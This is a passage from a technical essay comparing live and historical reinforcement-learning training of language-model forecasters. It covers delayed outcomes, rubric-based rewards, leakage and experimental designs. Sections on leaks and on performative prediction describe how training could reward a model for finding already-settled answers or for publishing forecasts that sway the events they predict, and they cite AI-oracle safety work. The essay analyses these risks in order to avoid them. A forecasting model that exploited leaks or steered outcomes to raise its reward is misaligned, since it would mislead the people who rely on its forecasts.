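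To avoid the first problem, trainers would have to write into each question how it resolves if the event is postponed, and apply that rule when the source doesn't report an outcome.

### Why the first outcomes are nearly all yes

FutureWorld's questions all have the same one-day deadline, so yes and no outcomes arrive together. Questions with longer deadlines can resolve yes early, but they usually can't resolve no until the deadline.

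Take a large number of 90-day questions, each with a 30% chance of resolving yes, and assume the event is equally likely on each day if it hasn't happened yet. The daily chance is then about 0.4%. The share that has resolved by day $d$, for any $d$ below 90, is

$$1 - 0.7^{d/90}$$

| Day | Resolved yes | Resolved no | Share of yes among resolved questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 11% | 0% | 100% |
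| 60 | 21% | 0% | 100% |
| 89 | 30% | 0% | 100% |
| 90 | 30% | 70% | 30% |

If trainers ask 500 such questions a day and use each outcome as it arrives, they will collect about 7,150 outcomes in the first 90 days, all of them yes. At 32 questions per update, this gives about 220 updates that all favour the highest forecast in each group. Noes then start to arrive at 350 a day, but by then the model may answer close to 1 on every question. If all its rollouts for a question give the same number, their advantages are zero and the noes can't correct it.

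If this early period doesn't ruin the model, the problem largely disappears once it ends. Each day then brings 150 yes outcomes from questions of various ages and 350 no outcomes from questions asked 90 days earlier, which matches the true rate of 30% yes. The match lasts only if the number of questions asked per day stays steady. If the trainers double that number every 90 days, the yes outcomes come mostly from newer, larger batches, while the no outcomes come from a batch half the size of today's. About 39% of the arriving outcomes are then yes, although the true rate hasn't changed.

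Holding every outcome until the question's deadline removes the bias completely and requires no estimation. But the average yes, which arrives around day 42, then waits another 48 days, and its rollout becomes staler.

Weighting is meant to avoid that wait. The trainers divide each outcome's contribution by the chance that an outcome of its kind would have arrived by now. In the example, 37% of the eventual yeses have arrived by day 30, so each would get a weight of 2.7. But none of the noes have arrived, so weighting can't make up for their absence.

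The method can work when some noes arrive early, for instance because parliament votes the bill down. If 10% of the noes arrive by day 30, they make up 7% of all questions, while the yeses that have arrived make up 11%. Weighting each no by 10 and each yes by 2.7 restores the true proportions of 70% noes and 30% yeses. The few early noes then carry most of the weight, which makes the updates noisier. They also have to represent all the later noes, and a bill that loses an early vote may have little in common with one that never reaches a vote.

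A third approach is to model the delay. Advertisers have long had a similar problem, but with the opposite bias. Someone who clicks on an advertisement today may buy the product next week, and no one reports that a purchase will not happen. A system that counts every click that has not yet led to a purchase as a failure will underestimate the chance of a sale. Olivier Chapelle's 2014 work on advertising conversions fits two models together, one for whether a click will lead to a purchase and one for how long the purchase will take. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *DMRL*, survey later methods, including correcting the false failures afterwards and accounting for the time since the click.

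A forecaster would make the advertisers' mistake if it counted pending questions as noes. On day 30 it would then learn a rate of 11%, while leaving those questions out gives 100%. The delay model falls between them. Let $p$ be the chance that a question resolves yes and $F$ the fraction of eventual yeses that arrive by the question's current age. If the question is still pending, its chance of resolving yes is

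$$\frac{p(1-F)}{1-pF}$$

With $p = 0.30$ and $F = 0.37$, this is 0.21. The trainers can use 0.21 as a temporary outcome for pending questions and 1 for resolved ones. The average over all questions is then $0.11 \times 1 + 0.89 \times 0.21 = 0.30$, which matches $p$.

The model's own forecast can serve as a starting value for the probability in the formula, even though that is the probability the model is supposed to learn. If the model forecasts 0.50, the temporary outcome for a pending question is 0.39 and the average over all questions is 0.45, so training lowers the forecast. Repeating the calculation with each new forecast lowers it further, until it settles at 0.30. The fact that the pending questions have not yet resolved yes provides the information that the missing noes would have given.

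The main risk is getting $F$ wrong. Parliaments often pass bills just before a recess, so perhaps only 10% of the eventual yeses arrive in the first 30 days. Trainers who assume 37% will see 3% of the questions resolve yes by day 30 and conclude that the overall chance is $0.03/0.37$, or about 0.08, instead of 0.30. To estimate $F$ properly, they need questions of the same type whose deadlines have passed.

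Waiting for the deadline is therefore the better default for forecasting. Most outcomes in the example are noes, which arrive only at the deadline, and the early yeses are of little use without them. A delay model is more attractive for questions that run for a year or more, or when trainers have a large historical record to estimate the timing from. Trainers could also correct the temporary outcomes once the real ones arrive, as with provisional updates on a market price.

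### Grading the reasoning instead

UniPat AI, a company that builds forecasting systems, also avoids the wait for outcomes. Its system Echo generates live questions and rewards the model for how it reasons about them. The company calls this approach Train-on-Future, according to Machine Heart's article *Echo*. A language model grades each rollout from 1 to 5 against a written rubric. The criteria include whether the reasoning considers early signs of the event and outside causes that could trigger it, and whether it combines several causes into one account.

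UniPat uses a language model to propose candidate rubrics and a search to improve them, separately for each subject area. A rubric is good if it ranks forecasting models in nearly the same order as their Elo ratings. As in chess, these ratings come from matches. Each match compares two models' forecasts of the same question, made at the same time, and is scored using the real outcome. The search measures agreement between the two rankings by Spearman correlation, which is 1 for identical rankings and about 0 for unrelated ones. Outcomes therefore influence training only through the choice of rubric, and the reward is available as soon as the rollout ends.

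UniPat justifies this by arguing that single outcomes are noisy and a model can overfit to them. That is a fair point, since a grade doesn't depend on whether the bill happened to pass and so may give a much steadier signal.

Han and colleagues object that a rubric puts an extra step between the reward and the goal of accurate forecasting. Suppose one rollout on the bill discusses five causes in detail and forecasts 0.60, while another mentions two and forecasts 0.30, which is the true chance. A rubric about causes would always score the first rollout higher, even though the second earns a better Brier reward on average (−0.21 against −0.30). If the rubric doesn't score the forecast itself, training also has no direct way to correct a model that exaggerates.

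UniPat's method for selecting rubrics doesn't rule this out. Better models may write fuller analyses because they are more capable overall, so a rubric that rewards fullness would rank the models correctly. But training compares several rollouts from one model on one question, and among those rollouts a longer list of causes may not come with a better forecast. To justify the reward, UniPat would need to show that higher-graded rollouts from the same model score better once the questions resolve.

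The search could also find rubrics that look good only by chance. If it uses the 12 models on UniPat's leaderboard, a rubric unrelated to forecasting skill has about a 5% chance of reaching a correlation of 0.5 and about a 0.1% chance of exceeding 0.8. A search through many candidates would turn up some rubrics like this, so UniPat would have to test the winning rubric on models not used in the search.

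It is not entirely clear whether Echo also uses outcomes as a direct reward. Han and colleagues describe its reward as based on rubrics rather than outcomes, but according to an ohsem.me report on the company's announcement, the criteria cover both agreement with the outcome and the structure of the reasoning.

UniPat's claimed results for its model, EchoZ-1.0, don't settle the argument either. The model ranked first on the company's own leaderboard in March 2026 with an Elo rating of 1034.2, ahead of Gemini 3.1 Pro at 1032.2 and Claude Opus 4.6 at 1017.2. On the usual Elo scale, a 2-point lead means winning 50.3% of matches. EchoZ-1.0 also splits each question among several agents working in parallel, which could account for a small lead even if the rubrics contributed nothing.

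Machine Heart also reports that EchoZ-1.0 had a better Brier score than Polymarket's traders on 63.2% of political questions, and on 57.9% of questions where the traders' confidence was between 55% and 70%. A model can win most of these comparisons and still forecast worse on average. Suppose the market gives an event a probability of 0.70, which is correct, and a model gives it 0.80. The model will have the better score whenever the event occurs, which is 70% of the time, but its average Brier score will be 0.22, worse than the market's 0.21. If prices between 55% and 70% were well calibrated, a model that only made them more extreme would win about 62% of comparisons, more than EchoZ-1.0's 57.9%. The average Brier scores of the model and the market on the same questions would be much more informative.

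### Live runs with longer delays

No published project seems to have trained a language model's weights on the outcomes of live forecasts that took longer than a day to resolve. Systems that deal with longer delays either keep the model's weights fixed or replace the outcome with a signal that arrives sooner.

The time-series agent that Hu and colleagues built does the former. Two of its methods for handling late outcomes would also work for a forecaster with trainable weights. First, the agent starts out relying on calibration from before deployment and gives its live record a weight of $N/(N+\tau)$, where $N$ is the number of completed forecasts and $\tau$ is a constant that controls how quickly the weight grows. With $\tau = 20$, the weight would be one third after ten outcomes and five sixths after 100. Second, if only part of an outcome is available, the agent scores that part, and if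 nothing is available, it leaves its settings unchanged.

Zhang and colleagues train a model on early estimates of a delayed result. Their system tunes advertising on a short-video platform, where the results that matter take seven days to accumulate. One language model edits a document of instructions, a second agent follows them to change the platform's settings, and an experiment on real users measures the effect. A separate predictor estimates the seven-day result from the first day's data, and the first model learns from that estimate. The relation between first-day and seven-day results differed considerably between groups of users, so a predictor trained on everyone together would mostly fit the largest group. A forecaster that learned from early signs would have the same difficulty, because a good first week may mean one thing for a bill and another for an election campaign. The model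 can also learn errors from the estimates, as it can from temporal-difference targets.

A live run on long questions would take longer than FutureWorld but would not need much more computation. Eight daily batches of 90-day questions would be complete on day 98. The trainers could ask one-day, seven-day, 30-day and 90-day questions every evening, hold each outcome until its deadline, and train on the short questions while the long ones are pending. They would also keep a copy of the original model and have both models forecast a new set of 90-day questions each month. If the trained model did better on these, practice on short questions would have carried over to long ones, and trainers could get much of the benefit without waiting. FutureWorld could not test for this because it both trained and tested its models on events due the next day.

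## Historical and live training compared

Every live question becomes a historical one when it resolves, so both kinds of training can use the same events. The two kinds of training differ in when the model makes its forecast and what it can read then.

| | Historical training | Live training |
|---|---|---|
| Questions per month of events | About 150 in AlphaBet and 2,250 in OpenForecaster, all usable at once | About 9,700 in FutureWorld, each usable only after it resolves |
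| Leakage | Through the weights, the search results or the question itself | Only if the answer is public or nearly settled when the model forecasts |
| Policy lag | None if the trainers update at once | About 10 to 19 updates with a one-day delay, about 900 with a 90-day delay |
| Range of horizons | Days to weeks so far, limited by the time since the model's cutoff | One day so far, limited by the trainers' patience |
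| Training the model's own searching | Possible with a saved archive | Possible on the current web |
| Repeatability | Trainers can rerun the same questions with new settings | Each day happens once |
| Fit to the present world | As recent as the newest question in the set | As recent as the latest outcome, but from older forecasts |

Live training's apparent advantage in the first row mostly reflects how people wrote the questions. FutureWorld creates questions by filling in templates, while AlphaBet's 1,028 events came from a prediction market over seven months. Trainers could just as easily apply FutureWorld's templates to last year's temperatures and prices. The advantage of historical training is that they could use a whole year of those questions this week.

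### The case for each

Chandak and colleagues, who trained OpenForecaster, argue that waiting for events to happen makes feedback too slow. A model's training data contains nothing about events after its cutoff, so for the model, predicting last month's events is still forecasting.

Speed also matters because experiments go wrong. Trainers who find a bug in a historical run can fix it and start again the next day, but a bug in a live run on 90-day questions sets them back months. Even a small mishap in live forecasting is permanent, because the same questions can't be asked live again. *Belief-State Management Meets Rubric Rewards for Agentic Forecasting* (Chai, Liao and colleagues, 2026) reports tests of several models on ForecastBench, a public benchmark that releases new questions every two weeks, and one model has no score because of a missed submission.

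Han and colleagues argue that a forecaster should learn continually from a changing world. They say this requires a stream of new questions, rewards based on real outcomes, and training that includes the model's own searches. In their view, a static collection of historical questions can't provide this.

That is true of a static collection, but trainers can add to a historical collection every day. If they save the evidence each day, then on 31 May they can regenerate the March forecast of the bill. The model then learns from the outcome on the same day as it would in live training, but without the policy lag. Goel and colleagues suggest using FutureSim's replayed news to study continual learning through weight updates, although they expect this to need more data than methods that don't change the weights.

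Han and colleagues' point about searching was fair when they made it, because the earlier historical projects they discuss gave the model evidence collected in advance. Ye, Zhang and colleagues have since trained a model to do its own searches in a saved archive. Live training still has the advantage that the model practises with the search engine it will later use. In *ForecastGym*, Tao, Li and Fan (2026) recorded what four commercial search services returned for the same open questions. Switching services changed a model's Brier score by up to 0.043, more than the spread between the models they tested. Search habits learned in a news archive may therefore be less useful on a commercial search engine.

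Live questions also avoid hints that come from writing or choosing questions after the event. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* gives the example of a question asking whether a body would be found in a trash can on a particular block in Detroit. Nobody would ask this before the event, so the question suggests that the answer is yes. In other cases, the fact that a question has resolved gives away the answer. If a model knows that it is 2025 and that the question "Will Queen Elizabeth live to be 100?" has resolved, it can infer that the answer is no, because she would have turned 100 in 2026. The paper found that at least 3.8% of the questions in one dataset and at least 10% in another needed little or no forecasting because of such hints.

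### Is a live question always open?

Han and colleagues write that in live prediction "data leakage is prevented by construction". This holds if the event is still undecided when the model forecasts it. FutureWorld selects only questions whose outcomes are expected to be available the next day, which doesn't guarantee that the event is still undecided at the time of the forecast.

For example, a football match could end an hour before the model forecasts it, while the website that supplied the question posts the result overnight. A model that finds the score elsewhere would earn an almost perfect reward, and the update would reinforce the search that found it, as with a historical leak. This kind of search would at least remain useful on similar live questions, but it wouldn't help the model forecast a bill that is 90 days from its deadline.

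Other questions are nearly settled. FutureWorld's separate daily benchmark includes the question "Will Trump visit North Korea by April 30?" The benchmark's questions are due the next day, so the answer is almost certainly no if nobody has announced a trip. Such questions improve the average score without showing much skill, and the model learns little from them. If four rollouts give forecasts between 0.01 and 0.03 and the event doesn't happen, their rewards differ by at most 0.0008.

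None of FutureWorld's filters checks whether the answer is already known or obvious. ForecastGym, by contrast, excludes markets priced below 10% or above 90% and those that close within 48 hours, and it stops collecting evidence once the event starts. Its price filter uses only information from the day of selection, so unlike Forecast-Dojo's filter, it doesn't select questions by their outcome.

The 48-hour rule would exclude every question in FutureWorld. Trainers who want next-day feedback could instead have a separate model search for each answer just before the forecast, then drop the questions whose answers it finds. Many easy questions would remain, because the outcome is often nearly settled a day before the deadline.

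### Forecasts that change the outcome

A live forecast can change the outcome if people read it, whereas a historical outcome is fixed before the model forecasts it. *Performative Prediction* (2023) traces this worry to the economist Oskar Morgenstern, who thought that any authoritative economic forecast would alter the activity it was meant to predict. A forecast can make the outcome it predicts less likely or more likely. For example, a forecast of heavy traffic may send drivers elsewhere and turn out wrong, while a forecast that a bill will pass may win the bill the votes it needs.

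In 2020, Perdomo and colleagues introduced performative prediction, the modern framework for studying how predictions affect the world. The survey *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (2026) describes a repeating cycle in which people train a model, its predictions change the world, and the data change as a result.

Suppose the bill has a 0.30 chance of passing if nobody reads a forecast. Publishing a forecast of 0.30 changes nothing, but publishing 0.90 persuades wavering members to join the likely winners, which raises the chance to 0.90. The table shows the average Brier reward for each forecast.

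| Forecast | Chance if published | Reward if published | Chance if unread | Reward if unread |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.30 | 0.30 | −0.21 | 0.30 | −0.21 |
| 0.90 | 0.90 | −0.09 | 0.30 | −0.57 |

Both published forecasts are perfectly calibrated, but 0.90 earns more reward because it makes the outcome easier to predict. Training could therefore favour it even though the model has no plan to influence parliament. If nobody reads the forecasts before the question resolves, neither can change the outcome, and 0.30 earns much more.

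Perdomo and colleagues distinguish two properties. A model is performatively stable if retraining it on the outcomes it helped to cause would not change it. It is performatively optimal if no other model would score better when each is scored on the outcomes it would help to cause. In the example, publishing 0.30 and publishing 0.90 are both stable, but only 0.90 is optimal.

GRPO weakens the pull towards the optimal forecast but doesn't remove the effect of publication. All rollouts in a group share one outcome, so a more predictable outcome benefits them all, and subtracting the mean cancels this benefit. But the published rollout still gains by moving the outcome towards its own forecast. Suppose that three rollouts forecast 0.90, one forecasts 0.30, and the trainers publish one at random. Each 0.90 rollout then has an average advantage of +0.045 and the 0.30 rollout has −0.135, so training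 reinforces whichever answer the model already gives most often. If none is published, the averages are −0.09 and +0.27, and training favours the correct answer.

Armstrong and O'Rorke (2017), in *Good and safe uses of AI Oracles*, propose withholding answers for this reason. An oracle is an AI system that only answers questions. A random event occasionally erases the answer before anyone can read it, and the oracle's reward depends only on those cases. *Modeling AGI Safety Frameworks with Causal Influence Diagrams* (2019) explains that the oracle then has no incentive to influence what happens after people read an answer, because this no longer affects its reward.

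Trainers of a live forecaster can keep all rollouts unread until the questions resolve. If they also run a public forecasting service, they could train only on a random tenth of the questions and publish nothing about those. At FutureWorld's rate, this would leave about 32 usable questions a day, enough for one update.

Two of Armstrong and O'Rorke's warnings apply to this arrangement. First, if one oracle's answer is erased, nobody should ask a second oracle the same question, because the first would then be predicting a world in which people read the second one's answer. Similarly, keeping the training rollouts private doesn't protect the reward if the company publishes forecasts of the same events by another copy of the model. Second, somebody must be able to observe the outcome when the answer is erased. A forecast of whether a medical treatment will work can be scored only if doctors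 test the treatment without having read the forecast.

Withholding a model's forecasts prevents it from influencing the event only if it has no other way to do so. A model that can only search is fairly safe in this respect, but one that posts online or trades on a market could affect the outcome even if nobody reads its final probability.

Both historical training and unread live training teach the model what happens when nobody reads its forecasts, so the forecasts may be wrong once people do read them, as when a published 0.30 prompts the government to offer the small coalition party a concession. *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events* (2025) shows that one can always efficiently find predictions that influence events and are still calibrated, but warns that these aren't always desirable. The published forecast of 0.90 is an example. *Counterfactual Planning in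 AGI Systems* (2021) points out that we would want people to act on a forecast of danger and so prove it false.

### The missing comparison

No published experiment appears to have trained the same starting model both ways. The existing results don't show which is better, because they come from different models, questions, horizons and search tools. FutureWorld trained small models on yes/no questions due the next day, while AlphaBet trained a much larger one on questions with several options, often weeks before they closed.

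Comparing the improvements in Brier score wouldn't solve this, because the score depends heavily on the mix of questions. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* gives the example of a test with 50 questions that each have a 50% chance of resolving yes and 50 that each have a 5% chance. A forecaster who is perfect on the 5% questions but has no skill on the 50% questions scores 0.125. One who has no skill on the 5% questions but improves from 0.25 to 0.15 on the 50% questions gets a better (lower) score of about 0.10. A small gain on one set of questions can therefore require more skill than a large gain on another.

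A direct comparison would start with copies of one openly released model. From 1 January to 1 March, the trainers would ask 500 new questions each evening, with deadlines 1, 7 and 30 days away. They would save each question's wording, every search result, a wide archive of that day's pages, and the token probabilities. They would then train the copies in three ways:

| Training | Evidence | When rewards arrive |
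|---|---|---|
| Live | The web on the forecast date | At the question's deadline |
| Delayed replay | The saved evidence | After as many updates as in live training |
| Immediate replay | The saved evidence | As soon as the rollouts are complete |

Live training would end on 31 March, when the last deadline passes, and the replays would run in April. All three runs would use the same questions, numbers of rollouts and updates, and correction for old rollouts. From 1 May, the trainers would freeze all the models, including an untrained copy, and have them forecast new events using the current web. Nobody would read these forecasts until the questions resolved.

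A gap between live training and delayed replay would show how much the saved evidence differs from the real web because of missing pages or leaks. A gap between the two replays would mainly show the effect of policy lag, although immediate replay also reveals some outcomes earlier than a live model could learn them. All three models would have trained on the same outcomes by the time of the test, so none would have an advantage from more recent news.

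The test wouldn't need to be very large. If two models' forecasts typically differ by 0.1 and about 30% of events occur, the difference between their Brier scores on one question has a standard deviation of about 0.09. An average difference of 0.01 would then be two standard errors from zero after about 340 independent questions. Training runs also vary by chance, so each method would need several runs. The live runs would have to happen at the same time, because the trainers can't repeat the live period.

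ForecastGym provides part of the necessary system. It records search results every two days while questions are open and replays them after the outcomes are known. When Tao and colleagues reran the same searches after the questions had settled, the results effectively revealed the outcome for up to 92% of the questions, despite date filters. Trainers therefore need to save the evidence while the questions are still open. But ForecastGym's first release has only 150 questions, and a separate language model chose the search queries. A model could use the release to practice judging evidence, but if it learned to write new queries, there would often be no recorded results for them.

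Trainers could first test the archive without training a model. They would have one frozen model forecast questions live and then forecast the same questions again from the saved archive. If its average Brier score improved from 0.20 live to 0.17 in the replay, the archive would probably be leaking information, and the trainers could fix it before using it for training.

### Mixed designs

The simplest mixed design is to train on historical questions and test on live ones. Training feedback stays fast, and if the model has learned to exploit leaks, that won't raise its test score. The live test needs only a few hundred outcomes, far fewer than live training would.

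Trainers could also use historical tests to decide which models are worth testing live. *Agentic Time Machine as an Infrastructure for Future-Event Forecasting* (Chai, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) describes a test in which agents searched today's web to answer old questions while a language model removed pages that were too recent or revealed the answer. The filter lowered scores by 25 to 37 points out of 100. With the filter, the agents' historical scores correlated at 0.92 with live scores on the FutureX benchmark. This is encouraging, but the 11 data points came from only five forecasting methods. A correlation of 0.92 among five independent points would have a 95% confidence interval from about 0.2 to 0.99.

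The filter would be riskier in training because it has access to the answer. Suppose one article in February predicts that the bill will pass and another predicts that it will fail. If the bill passes, the filter may remove the first for hinting at the outcome and keep the second. Chai, Zheng and colleagues acknowledge that it can block such articles. A model trained on the remaining articles could learn to discount good evidence.

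Another design trains the forecaster on grades for its work instead of outcomes, and uses live questions only for testing. Chai, Liao and colleagues first taught a 35-billion-parameter model to pause regularly and summarise its evidence and current probability. They then trained it by reinforcement learning, using another model to grade its searches, use of evidence and reasoning between summaries without seeing the outcome. They compared GRPO with proximal policy optimisation (PPO), an older method that uses a critic. The table shows Brier scores on two sets of live questions.

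| Model | 126 Polymarket questions | 229 ForecastBench questions |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 0.221 | 0.198 |
| Taught to write summaries | 0.162 | 0.192 |
| Then trained on grades with GRPO | 0.160 | 0.176 |
| Then trained on grades with PPO | 0.147 | 0.151 |

The grades seem to have helped, especially on ForecastBench, although most of the improvement on Polymarket came before reinforcement learning. This is better evidence for grading than UniPat's leaderboard, because it compares successive stages of one model on the same questions. But PPO made the Polymarket score worse when the model worked without summaries and received one grade for the whole rollout.

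Chai, Liao and colleagues justify the grades with a study of 150 rollouts on 30 live questions. Rollouts with reasoning errors predicted the correct outcome about as often as those without. They take this as a sign that bad reasoning can't be detected from outcomes. The result could also mean that these errors did little harm to the forecasts, in which case a reward for avoiding them would have little value. Thirty questions are too few to tell which explanation is right.

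In a fourth design, regeneration, people write the questions and save the evidence before anyone knows the answers. This keeps hints from hindsight out of the wording, and trainers can rerun the training as often as they like. They still have to wait 90 days for the first 90-day outcomes, and the current model may have learned an outcome since the forecast date. Trainers can check for this by testing a model snapshot from the forecast date on the same saved evidence. If the current model does much better than the snapshot on these questions but no better on new live ones, it is probably recalling outcomes.

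Trainers could also start with historical questions and finish with a short live stage. The historical questions would supply the thousands of outcomes needed for good calibration, and the live stage would let the model practise on the current web. To check whether the live stage was worthwhile, trainers could give a second copy of the model the same number of extra updates on historical questions instead, then test both copies on later events.
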